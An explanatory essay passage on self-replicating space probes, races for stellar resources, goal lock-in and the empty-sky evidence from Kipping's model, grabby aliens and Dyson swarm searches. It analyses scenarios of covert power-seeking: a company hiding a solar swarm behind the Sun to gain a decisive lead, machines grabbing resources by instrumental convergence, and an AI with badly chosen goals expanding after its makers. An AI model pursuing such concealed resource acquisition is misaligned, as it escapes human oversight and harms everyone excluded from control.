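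All these limits depend on what dark energy is. Physicists describe it by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is exactly −1 if that density stays constant. The measurements Ord cites put w within about 10 per cent of −1. If w were between −1 and −1/3, the reachable universe would still be finite. Above −1/3, there would be no limit to the number of galaxies a probe could reach, although it would eventually find only decayed matter or regions other civilisations had already settled. Below −1, the expansion of the universe would tear apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms after a finite time, and machines saving their energy for later would have to use it before then.

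## Who ends up with the resources, and what they are used for

Physics limits how many resources machines can reach, but it doesn't determine which machines will hold those resources or what they will do with them. If machines spread in thousands of hops, the ones that put everything into spreading will probably take over the frontier. If one system sends probes directly to most of its targets, there are too few generations for that to happen, and the goals of whoever launches first matter far more. A lead of a few years in building the first Dyson swarm could decide who launches first.

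### Does spreading favour machines that only spread?

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson argues that we can predict how settlers at the frontier will eventually behave without knowing what the first settlers wanted. He assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star, so it goes to whoever arrives first. He also assumes that settlers' values differ or can change, and that each settled system makes its own decisions. Under these assumptions, after enough generations, everyone at the frontier will descend from settlers who kept up the highest average speed.

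This pressure uses up whatever surplus a frontier system has. In Hanson's model, a system at the leading edge may launch a huge number of probes, but on average only one survives to settle a new star. If more survived, settlers could trade some of the surviving probes for speed, by launching earlier or aiming farther, and their descendants would pull ahead. The pressure also makes tougher probes extremely valuable. If one probe in a trillion survives the flight, halving the risk per light-year raises that to one in a million, so a system would spend up to a million times as many resources on each tougher probe.

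In Hanson's account, settlers use whatever supports fast growth and then move on, because they would lose their place at the frontier if they waited for slow projects to produce a return. He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Multiplying the number of stars behind such a frontier by the full output of each star would therefore overstate the civilisation's power.

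Sandberg replies that selection needs many generations and long-distance settlement involves few. Suppose one replicator in a million has a design that leaves 1 per cent more descendants per generation. That design would take about 1,400 generations to become as common as all the others combined. In the reference case, that many short hops would take 83,000 years and cover 7,000 light-years, well within the size of the Milky Way. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs only two or three generations, so the design's share would rise only from one in a million to 1.03 in a million.

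Hanson's probes fly much farther than the spacing between stars, although Sandberg describes their settlement distances as small. The two models differ mainly in the number of hops. Sandberg also doubts that a race for speed would use up much of the universe, because dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can usefully go. Raising the Lorentz factor γ from 2 to 100 million would require harvesting energy from a region only 464 times wider. The exception is a contest in which both sides have reached the speed limit and keep launching extra probes for more chances to win.

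Machines with other goals could also copy the fast strategy while it helps them expand, then use the resources for something else once few empty stars remain. The instructions for those goals would add almost no weight, since a gigabyte stored at the density of DNA weighs 8 trillionths of a gram. If that extra weight slowed a 30-gram replicator in the same proportion, it would fall about one light-day behind over 10 billion light-years. In an endless universe, even that lag would eventually let faster machines block the way ahead, but cosmic expansion puts the remaining galaxies out of reach before that happens.

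This plan takes patience, since machines near the frontier might have to postpone what they value for billions of years. Hanson (2008) argues that the mix of strategies will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but on larger scales they mostly compete, and selection has more influence on the result.

### Racing for the same stars

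Sandberg also works out what happens when two groups from the same place race for the same stars. Each group makes a share f of its matter into probes and converts the rest into launch energy without loss. The energy available per kilogram of probe then gives γ = 1/f, so the speed is

v = c√(1 − f²)

The last column of the table allows for braking with the best possible rocket, which turns all its fuel into light.

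| Share made into probes | Speed | Replicators delivered per 100 replicator masses of matter |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.14c | 86 |
| 90% | 0.44c | 56 |
| 50% | 0.87c | 13 |
| 10% | 0.995c | 0.5 |

Halving the travel time, from 0.44c to 0.87c, costs more than three quarters of the replicators.

If both groups can see each other's plans, the one with more matter wins every star. Suppose group A has 60 units of matter, group B has 40, and both send 20 units of probes to the same stars 1,000 light-years away, using the rest of their matter to accelerate them. A's probes travel at 0.94c and B's at 0.87c, so A's arrive 94 years earlier. B could instead send 10 units of probes to half of the stars at 0.97c, fast enough to win those. But if A knows this plan, it can use 45 units on the contested half and arrive seven years before B. Its other 15 units are enough to reach the remaining stars at 0.75c,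 and B has sent no probes there. B can therefore win stars only if it keeps its choice of targets secret.

Greater resources give a group less of an advantage when probes travel near the speed of light. Over 1,000 light-years, a probe with a Lorentz factor (γ) of 100 arrives only five years before one with a γ of 10, although it takes about ten times the energy. A group with a tenth of the resources could therefore arrive first by launching six years earlier.

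Launching early is risky while technology is still improving, because a faster probe launched later may arrive first. A 0.8c probe can leave up to 750 years after a 0.5c probe and still overtake it on a 1,000 light-year journey, but only up to 3.75 years after it on a 5 light-year journey. Sandberg concludes that rational rivals might all wait until their technology stops improving, when the richest wins. A poorer rival therefore has a reason to launch early and in secret. A richer rival should launch early only if it expects future gains in speed to be smaller than its advantage in resources.

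The richer side can also lose by aiming too far at first. In Sandberg's 200-light-year race, one group starts with 20 per cent of a solar system's resources and its rival with the other 80 per cent. The poorer group gathers nearby resources first and arrives after 214 years, while the richer one takes 240. The poorer group would lose if conversion took 50 years, as in the reference case. The richer group could avoid the risk by claiming the nearby systems too.

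### Can a latecomer take a settled star?

All these races are based on the assumption that the first to arrive keeps the star. Sandberg argues that it would, because a defender able to turn matter into energy could threaten to destroy everything the invader came for. The invader would then have spent resources on the attack and gained nothing.

A defender's threat to destroy its own resources fails against an invader that wants something else, such as the destruction of a rival or an end to whatever the defender is doing. The threat also depends on destroying a star's fuel quickly, which nobody knows how to do. Without that ability, the defender can only wreck its own swarm, and the invader can build another. The threat also may not be believable, since carrying it out would end the defender's plans too. A machine could program itself in advance to carry out the threat, but an attacker many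 light-years away would have trouble checking the program.

New arrivals have the weakest defences. In the race between A and B, a 94-year lead gives A time to finish converting the system before B's probes arrive. If machines double annually, a five-year lead gives A only 32 times as much machinery as B's replicator brings, and both sides would still be tiny.

Once a swarm exists, distance favours the defender. An attacker 100 light-years away sees the target as it was 100 years ago and learns the result of a strike 100 years after it lands. The defender can repair damage with local material and sunlight, while the attacker must send everything across interstellar space. But the defender must maintain constant surveillance and protection, because a beam travelling at the speed of light arrives without warning unless something farther out intercepts it.

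### Earth, the Solar System and the galaxy

A single group could gain control of the long-term future at any of three stages. It could dominate Earth through the most powerful AI or the first self-replicating industry. If nobody does, a group could dominate the Solar System by building the first large swarm. If several groups share the Sun, one could still come to dominate the galaxy.

The argument that the Solar System is the decisive stage depends on how much power a partial swarm would supply. With collectors that are one-third efficient, a swarm one-thousandth complete would supply 1.3 × 10²³ watts, about 6 billion times what humanity uses, and would need only ten more doublings to be finished. Its owner could stop others from launching, or shade their collectors by placing its own closer to the Sun. A group that headed straight for another star instead of building a swarm would have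 to launch with far less power, and within reach of whoever controlled the swarm.

The table shows how much a head start is worth if two groups begin with the same equipment, grow at the same rate and stop when they have used all the sunlight.

| Doubling time | Leader's size after a 1-year head start | Leader's final share | Leader's size after a 4-year head start | Leader's final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
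| 4 months | 8 times the rival's | 89% | 4,096 times | 99.98% |
| 8.5 months (the Mercury model) | 2.7 times | 73% | 50 times | 98% |
| 1 year | 2 times | 67% | 16 times | 94% |
| 18 months | 1.6 times | 61% | 6.3 times | 86% |

If equipment doubles every year, a rival that starts four years late would need 16 times as much equipment as the leader started with to catch up. A rival only one year behind would still get a third of the Sun's output, a very large amount of energy, if the leader allows it to keep building.

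One objection is that the contest could end on Earth before anyone builds a swarm. Humanity's power use could double about 13 times before it matched all the sunlight reaching the planet. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the leader pulls further ahead over those doublings. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last. After 13 doublings, the leader is nearly nine times the size of a rival that started a year later, whereas with steady growth it would be only twice the size. That gap might be enough to win without going into space, although capturing the rest of the Sun's output would still allow another 31 doublings for anyone who hasn't been stopped.

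A one-year gap is also unlikely to open up. A group able to build self-replicating industry in space could build it on Earth too, and its rivals would see the danger of waiting. If industry doubles every year, a rival that waits one year falls behind by a factor of two, which would take 25 years of delay in an economy growing at 2.8 per cent a year.

A company might gain a lead through secrecy. It could describe its solar collectors as the power supply for an asteroid mine and keep them out of sight behind the Sun. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a swarm that supplied as much power as humanity now uses would cover only about 6,700 square kilometres and give off roughly as much heat as an asteroid 90 kilometres across. If the swarm started at 1 square kilometre and doubled every year, it would reach that size in 13 years, which is more than enough time to gain a decisive lead if nobody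 understood what they were seeing.

The research would be harder to hide than the collectors. Nobody has yet built the mines, refineries, chip plants or power transmitters such an industry needs, and developing them together would probably take a programme larger than Apollo. An established space-mining company could more plausibly gain a secret lead, because it would already own most of the equipment. Laws on space mining and solar power, made long before anyone proposes building a Dyson swarm, could therefore affect who controls the Sun's energy.

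A single winner is least likely at the galactic stage, because groups that each own part of a swarm can all launch at close to the speed of light. At that speed, extra resources would let a group arrive only a few years earlier.

### Errors in copying

The first group keeps control only if its machines keep its goals. Von Neumann's design helps because each machine builds the next from a written description rather than by measuring itself. A defect in a part isn't passed on unless it damages the description or the equipment that copies it.

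Errors in the description do accumulate. Biologists use the term "error catastrophe" for a population that makes so many copying mistakes that working copies disappear. If each machine makes F copies and a share q of them work, the working population survives only if

F × q > 1

If each machine makes two copies of itself, more than half of all copies have to work for the population to survive, but one in 1,000 is enough if each machine makes 1,000. Copying errors are therefore mainly an extinction risk for machines that make few copies and don't check them.

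Checking the description for errors takes few resources. A probe can carry several copies and, for each bit, use the value found in most of them. Suppose the description has a trillion bits and one bit in a million flips at random during each flight. The table assumes one flight for each of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars and counts only new faults.

| Copies carried | Chance of any wrong bit after the vote | Systems with a new fault |
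|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 240 billion |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 million |
| 7 | 1 in 29 billion | 9 |
| 9 | 1 in 8 × 10¹⁵ | Almost certainly none |

Each extra copy would weigh a billionth of a gram at the density of DNA. The calculation assumes that errors occur independently in each copy. Voting can't correct a design fault that every copy shares, or a fault in the device that counts the votes.

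A harmful mutation that spreads faster than the original is more dangerous than one that simply breaks the machine. It might remove a limit on copying, for example, or treat other replicators as raw material. Ecologists' standard model of predators and prey shows what could happen next:

dN/dt = gN − kNM

dM/dt = ekNM − mM

N is the number of prey machines and M is the number of predators. Prey multiply at rate g, and k measures how often predators catch them. Each catch produces e new predators, and predators fail at rate m. The two populations rise and fall around a balance at N = m/(ek) and M = g/k.

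Neither number is zero, because predators run short of material as prey become rare. But predator machines that can lie dormant for millennia have a very low failure rate m, so they could keep their prey much rarer than animal predators keep theirs. The model also assumes that any predator can meet any prey, whereas predators behind the frontier can't catch prey travelling outward at the same speed. Predators also use starlight, so an outbreak might change which machines own the stars more than how many stars are in use.

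### Can goals stay fixed for millions of years?

Machines may come to behave differently even if their description is copied perfectly. Machines that learn will write new code for situations their makers didn't foresee, and two identical replicators sent to different stars will learn different things. Comparing stored copies can't show whether the new code still serves the original goal.

One remedy is to keep the original AI in storage and run it whenever its successors face an important decision. Unlike a human founder, it would not age or change its mind in storage, even over a million years. It could also inspect every new design before launch, when stopping a mistake is easiest. This works only if the original can understand machines much more advanced than itself and something can enforce its decisions.

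To lock in its goals, a group would need to store them accurately, apply them reliably to new cases, and have enough power to stop anyone from changing them. Within one star system, a group that controlled nearly all the power might manage this. Between stars, it would have to build enforcement into every probe before launch, because correcting a fault 5 light-years away would take at least 10 years from when the fault appeared. An outside civilisation could still end the arrangement.

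Accurate copying could preserve bad goals for as long as good ones, so machines could pass every test of copying accuracy and still keep their makers' mistakes for millions of years.

### Would most machines want more?

Many different goals give a machine a reason to gather energy and matter, which help it to compute, make backups, defend itself or build whatever it values. Philosophers call a subgoal that serves many goals "instrumentally convergent". Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2022) cites Bostrom's work on this idea as a reason to expect that a surviving civilisation would want to settle the stars.

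A machine won't necessarily pursue resources without limit just because they are useful. Gathering more takes time and energy, and may break a promise or conflict with something else the machine values. A machine that wants to keep one planet safe could be satisfied with a modest number of outposts. If each backup site has a one in 100 chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that ten sites all fail is one in 10²⁰. A machine that wants backups therefore has good reason to settle a few dozen systems but little reason to settle a billion.

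Limited aims do not rule out large-scale expansion. A cautious machine might claim stars it does not need, to keep them from a dangerous rival. Expansion is also much more likely if many groups can launch, because the most ambitious one determines its scale. If 1,000 groups each have an independent 1 per cent chance of wanting to expand without limit, at least one almost certainly will. If a single group controls the Solar System, the chance is only 1 per cent, and the outcome depends on that group's goals.

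Energy needs do little to restrain expansion in either case. A 1 per cent swarm could supply enough energy in seconds to launch a 30-gram replicator to every star within 1,000 light-years, so even a mild preference for expansion might be enough to cause it.

### How much an early choice is worth

Tarsney asks whether anything done now could have a predictable effect on such a distant future. His model compares $1 million spent on reducing the risk of human extinction with the same sum spent on public health, which he credits with 10,000 years of healthy life. The long-term value of the first project is

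p × ∫ (E + S × N(t)) × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is how much the project raises the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years. E is the yearly value of life on Earth, S is the yearly value of each settled star, and N(t) is the number of settled stars. The rate r covers all later events that would cancel the project's effect, such as a catastrophe or the rise of another civilisation that would have replaced humanity anyway.

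If settlement grows as a sphere and adds far more value than Earth alone, the result is

8π × p × S × n × s³ / r⁴

where n is the star density and s the frontier's speed. Doubling the speed multiplies the value by eight, while halving r multiplies it by 16. The table uses Tarsney's deliberately cautious figures, including a p of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 300 million people per star, and sets the value of the public health spending at 1.

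| Yearly rate of cancelling events | Frontier at 0.01c | Frontier at 0.083c | Frontier at 0.5c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.003 | 1.9 | 415 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33 | 19,000 | 2 million |

If the frontier expands at 0.1c, as Tarsney assumes, reducing extinction risk is the better option when r is below about one in 7,400 a year. Without settlement beyond Earth, r would have to be below one in 80 million a year.

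Tarsney spreads the Milky Way's stars evenly through a sphere 130,000 light-years in radius, which makes them about 180 times sparser than in the reference case. The break-even rate rises to about one in 2,400 a year if the stars have the reference density, the frontier moves at 0.083c and the disc is 1,000 light-years thick. Once the frontier fills the disc's thickness, the settled volume grows with the square of time, so speed matters somewhat less than the table suggests.

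In the model, with r at one in 100,000 a year and a frontier moving at 0.1c, the yearly contribution to the total value peaks after 300,000 years, and 99 per cent of the value has arrived within about a million years. The billions of reachable galaxies hardly affect the result unless r is around one in a billion a year or lower.

Nobody knows r, and calculating with its average gives badly wrong answers. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that r is one in 1,000 and a 1 per cent chance that it is one in a million. On Tarsney's figures, the expected value is then about 470,000 times that of the public health spending. Using the average r would give less than a thousandth of the public health value. Almost all of the higher figure comes from the 1 per cent case, and Tarsney warns that the argument for focusing on the distant future may depend on accepting small probabilities of enormous outcomes.

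Expansion could raise or lower r. Settling other stars protects a civilisation from local disasters such as asteroid impacts, but it also adds places where a wider disaster could start. If each system had a yearly chance of one in 10¹⁵ of starting a disaster that spread to all the others, 100 billion systems would raise r by one in 10,000. Successful goal lock-in would lower r, but it would preserve early mistakes as well as early successes.

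How the machines use each star can matter more than how many stars they hold. In Tarsney's cautious scenario, people live on planets. In his alternative, each star is used to run 10²⁵ simulated minds at a time, a figure from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. One star used that way would support about 130,000 times as many people as the whole Milky Way in the cautious scenario.

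## Testing the estimate against an empty sky

If expansion is as easy as the estimates suggest, machines from elsewhere could have filled half the universe by now even if only one galaxy in a million had ever launched them. Astronomers have found no convincing sign of them. The simplest explanation is that civilisations able to start an expansion are extremely rare. But the searches so far would miss many plausible Dyson swarms, and our living in an empty region is weaker evidence than it seems.

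### The Hart-Tipler argument

In 1975 Michael Hart argued that if extraterrestrials able to cross the galaxy had ever existed, they would have reached Earth, and that since they aren't here, they probably never existed. Frank Tipler's 1980 version, with self-copying probes, is stronger because a single launch would be enough. The timing is the strongest part of the argument. Vidal and colleagues calculate that a civilisation travelling at 0.1c could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed, so even if each crossing took fifty times as long, there would have been time for 90.

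It is harder to show that no probes are here, or that any civilisation able to send them would have done so. Vidal and colleagues call the argument flawed because people have barely searched for probes or traces of a visit. This is a good objection if the probes are small and inactive, but it doesn't apply to machines that take planets apart, because Mercury and the asteroid belt are still there.

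Replying to Tipler in 1983, Carl Sagan and William Newman warned that uncontrolled probes could spread through the galaxy like an infection, so advanced civilisations might refuse to build them. They also suggested that travellers had deliberately left the Solar System alone because intelligence was evolving here. Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, answers that the warning applies only to probes with primitive instructions, which copy themselves forever and consume things their makers wanted to keep. Makers who gave their probes better instructions could avoid that danger and still reach every star.

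### Kipping's model

The same argument applies to other galaxies. Kipping's model combines a constant chance λ per year that a galaxy starts an expansion, the speed u of the front and the earliest possible starting date. The share of galaxies that machines have filled is

f = 1 − e^(−X)

where X is the average number of expansions that could have reached a given galaxy by now, including any that started there. The exponential corrects for overlap, since a galaxy within reach of two fronts counts only once. X is

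X = λT + (4π/3) nλ ∫ r³ dt

where T is the time since expansions first became possible and n is the number of galaxies per unit of volume. The integral covers all starting times t, and r is how far a front that started at time t has travelled by today, measured on a map of present-day distances. If the universe weren't expanding, this would simplify to

X = λT + (π/3) nλu³T⁴

If expansions became possible 9.3 billion years ago and move at 0.1c, the oldest possible front has travelled 930 million light-years. At Kipping's density of one galaxy per 100 cubic megaparsecs, it has passed about 970,000 galaxies. Since expansions can start at any time in that period, the average front has passed a quarter as many, about 243,000. If one galaxy in a million has ever started an expansion, X is 0.24 and machines have filled 22 per cent of the universe. Accounting for the expansion of the universe raises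 this to about 50 per cent, because galaxies used to be closer together and the early fronts passed more of them.

Kipping mainly uses an earliest start of 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, since the Earth took about that long to produce a technological species. The more cautious choice is 7.3 billion years, which allows another 2.8 billion for the first rocky planets to form. The table gives Kipping's results for the expanding universe, except the 0.5c row and most of the last column, which follow from the formula.

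| Front speed | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Universe half full if one start per | Universe 99.9% full if one start per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 7.3 billion years | 240,000 galaxies | 24,000 galaxies |
| 0.1c | 4.5 billion years | 1 million galaxies | 100,000 galaxies |
| 0.5c | 4.5 billion years | 125 million galaxies | 12.5 million galaxies |
| Nearly c | 4.5 billion years | 1 billion galaxies | 100 million galaxies |

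The required number of starts falls with the cube of the speed, so a tenfold error in speed changes that number a thousandfold. Increasing the number of starts tenfold takes the universe from half full to almost completely full. The universe would therefore be about half full today only by coincidence.

### What our existence can tell us

Observers like us can arise only in places that machine expansion has not reached. Even if machines had filled 99.9 per cent of the universe, every naturally evolved civilisation would be in the remaining 0.1 per cent. We therefore can't conclude from our existence alone that most of the universe is empty.

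Observing the sky gives us more evidence, because light from an expansion arrives before the probes. Ignoring cosmic expansion, a civilisation a billion light-years from the starting point would have a billion years' warning of a front moving at 0.5c, but only 10 million years' warning at 0.99c. Very fast fronts are hard to observe in progress because they have already reached most of the places where they would be visible.

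Kipping's model also gives the chance that a place no front has reached would have an empty sky:

P = e^(−X[(c/u)³ − 1])

This assumes that a filled region looks different immediately and that astronomers could recognise it at any distance.

| Front speed | Chance of an empty sky if the universe is half full | Share of the universe full when that chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | Practically zero | 0.07% |
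| 0.5c | 0.8% | 9% |
| 0.8c | 52% | 52% |
| 0.99c | 98% | Almost 100% |

For expansion fronts slower than about 0.5c, an empty sky suggests that no more than about one galaxy in a billion has started an expansion, whatever the exact speed. This limit is a thousand times stricter than the one-in-a-million figure, but it holds only if astronomers would notice a region filled by such machines billions of light-years away.

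Olson also includes a delay between the arrival of the first probes and any visible change. In the default case, fronts move at 0.5c, the delay is 100 million years, and machines have filled 88 per cent of the universe. A filled region is visible from at least 99 per cent of the remaining places. In a faster case, with fronts at 0.94c and a delay of 800 million years, machines have filled 98.8 per cent of the universe, but a filled region is visible from only 2.5 per cent of the remaining places. A delay of 800 million years seems far too long if star systems take decades or even millennia to convert.

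Kipping discusses two ways to reason from our existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, we treat ourselves as a random choice from the observers who actually exist. We then learn almost nothing about the rest of the universe from living in an empty region, as long as some observers would exist either way. Under the self-indication assumption, we give more weight to possible universes with more observers. If civilisations and expansions become more common together, the number of observers peaks when X is 1 and machines have filled 63 per cent of the universe. With more expansions, too little room is left for new civilisations.

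The 63 per cent figure depends on the assumption that a fixed share of civilisations expand. If hardly any did, a universe could contain many more observers, and the self-indication assumption would favour that universe instead.

### Grabby aliens and hard steps

Hanson, Martin and colleagues estimate in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) that expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it spreads at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it holds and prevents others like us from arising there.

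Hanson and colleagues base their estimate on the hard-steps model, which the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. Suppose evolution has to complete n steps, each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within time T is then proportional to Tⁿ. With n = 6, their middle estimate, evolution is 64 times as likely to complete them all on a planet that stays habitable for twice as long. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, so if their planets are habitable, most civilisations should appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues explain our surprisingly early arrival by proposing that grabby civilisations will soon occupy all the empty space, so a civilisation like ours has to arise before then.

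"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" sets the rate at which grabby civilisations appear by treating today's date as a typical one for such a civilisation to begin. It infers their expansion speed from our empty sky, which makes speeds below about a third of the speed of light very unlikely. If our descendants became grabby, they would meet another such civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, at most about a thousandth of what it could have reached without rivals.

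In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose that there may have been no hard steps. Complex cells, animals and humans may each have had to wait until conditions on the Earth's surface suited them. They present this as a testable alternative and don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. If they are right, we no longer need a deadline to explain when we arrived, and the estimate that the universe is nearly half full loses much of its support. But civilisations would probably be more common, so the empty sky would be harder to explain.

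*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends hard steps partly because they give the simplest explanation for the absence of other intelligent life. That would be circular as an argument about expansion, because it uses the empty sky as evidence for the theory meant to explain it. Kipping's calculation makes no assumption about hard steps, so the dispute does not affect it.

### Searching for waste heat

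A Dyson swarm's waste heat would show up mostly as infrared light. Ellery reports that searches with the infrared satellites IRAS and ISO found no swarms. The G-HAT survey used data from WISE, a later infrared telescope, to look for whole galaxies in which machines had turned starlight into heat. According to Ivliev, it found no obvious cases.

Nearby galaxies are a weak test of fast expansion. Machines that had filled a galaxy 100 million light-years away would reach us within 200 million years at 0.5c, so we could see them there only if we lived during that short interval. Olson expects the nearest expansion to be much farther away, where astronomers would need specialised methods to detect it.

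In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs for partial swarms. WISE had usable detections of about 320,000 of them at both of its longest wavelengths, and 11,243 of those resembled a model of a star with a swarm. The team removed stars in dusty clouds, unreliable measurements and faint signals, which left 368. They then rejected 328 that overlapped with other objects in the images and another 33 for other problems, leaving seven candidates. All seven are red dwarfs with extra infrared light equal to 3 to 16 per cent of the star's output.

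Dust around a star can produce a similar signal, but astronomers rarely find dust discs around red dwarfs, and known discs are usually cooler and fainter. A galaxy behind the star is a more likely explanation. Some galaxies contain a black hole surrounded by hot dust, which makes them bright at the two longest WISE wavelengths but faint at shorter ones. WISE can't always separate such a galaxy from a star in front of it.

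Ren, Garrett and Siemion found radio sources close to three of the seven candidates, A, B and G (*Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, 2024). They then observed the source near G with networks of radio telescopes and identified it as an active galaxy (*High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere*, 2025). The shorter-wavelength infrared light came from the star's position, but the extra light at longer wavelengths came from near the galaxy.

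*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) checked the other six candidates and three newer ones. It found significant contamination for B and C, suggestive evidence for A and marginal evidence for E, F, H and J. Only candidates D and I showed no obvious sign of it. This test would miss a galaxy almost exactly behind a star, so both need sharper images before anyone can treat them as strong candidates.

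Chance alignments should be common enough to explain the whole list. Suazo and colleagues estimate that about one star in 90,000 has a suitable galaxy behind it, or about 55 in 5 million. They argue the rate shouldn't apply to the full sample because most of those stars have no clear detection at long wavelengths, but a background galaxy could supply that detection.

The positions of the candidates also don't fit a rapid expansion. In the reference case, a converted star's neighbours would follow about 60 years later, so astronomers should see a group of converted stars instead of a few scattered ones.

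The search would also miss many plausible swarms. Its initial models included only swarms covering at least 10 per cent of the star, but a swarm covering 1 per cent is enough to launch probes. The models also assumed temperatures of 100 to 700 kelvin, which excludes a 30-kelvin swarm built for efficient computing.

### Why the sky might be empty

Rarity explains the empty sky with the fewest assumptions, because it doesn't require different civilisations to make the same choice. If the rare step is the origin of life or intelligence, a machine civilisation starting here has already passed it and may find most of the reachable universe unclaimed. If other civilisations are starting at about the same time, it will get much less. In Olson's default case, a civilisation that starts today gets about 90,000 galaxies at Kipping's density, while a very early one gets hundreds of times more.

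A civilisation with rivals would also lose more territory by delaying. Each year of waiting moves its eventual border closer to home by half the distance a front travels in a year. Using Hanson and colleagues' estimates of when civilisations would meet, a million-year delay would lose roughly 0.08 to 0.75 per cent of the final territory, compared with 0.02 per cent from cosmic expansion alone.

The rare step could also lie ahead of us. Ivliev thinks few civilisations survive long enough to build self-running industry in space, and cites Garrett's suggestion that AI may destroy them first. But an AI that outlived its makers could expand in their place. Olson lists an AI with badly chosen goals as a possible cause of expansion. AI disasters therefore explain the empty sky only if the AI usually fails too, or has no reason to spread.

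Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect another civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one civilisation in 10,000 becomes grabby. Finding the ruins of one nearby would therefore be a bad sign for our own chances of expanding.

Expansion may also be much harder than the estimates assume. To explain an empty sky, it would have to be nearly impossible, not just slow, because even probes travelling at 0.01c could cross the Milky Way in 11 million years. Perhaps no small seed can rebuild a complete industry, or no probe can stop and restart after a long flight. A machine civilisation starting here would then have little more than the Sun's resources.

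If machines can travel between stars but not between galaxies, the empty sky is much easier to explain. The Milky Way would be empty as long as no civilisation in it had started an expansion, whatever happened in other galaxies. A civilisation starting here could still fill the Milky Way, but an estimate of its reach that included billions of other galaxies would be far too high.

Restraint works only if almost everyone practises it, since a single ambitious civilisation is enough to start an expansion. Ivliev argues that sending backups to other stars is rational whenever

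pV > c

where p is the chance of a disaster that would destroy a civilisation without backups, V is the value it places on survival and c is the cost of the backups. Probes take so little energy that many civilisations would meet this condition. Universal restraint would therefore need a reason that convinces everyone, or an older civilisation that enforces it. Machines starting here would have to expect to discover that reason or run into the enforcer.

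Ivliev's "quiet expansion" is the hardest explanation to rule out. If its small outposts avoided planets with life, Kipping's limits wouldn't apply, because new civilisations could still evolve. Ivliev suggests looking for inactive machines on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits. Ellery proposes searching the Moon for unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium, which old nuclear reactors could have left behind. Traces of asteroid mining would be hard to distinguish from the effects of natural processes.

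Quiet expansion also requires long-term restraint, because a single group of machines that began copying freely could take over the unused starlight. Ivliev thinks it more likely that no civilisation capable of such expansion arose close enough to reach us. If quiet machines are already here, a new civilisation would find nearly all the Sun's energy still available, but it might need their permission to use it.
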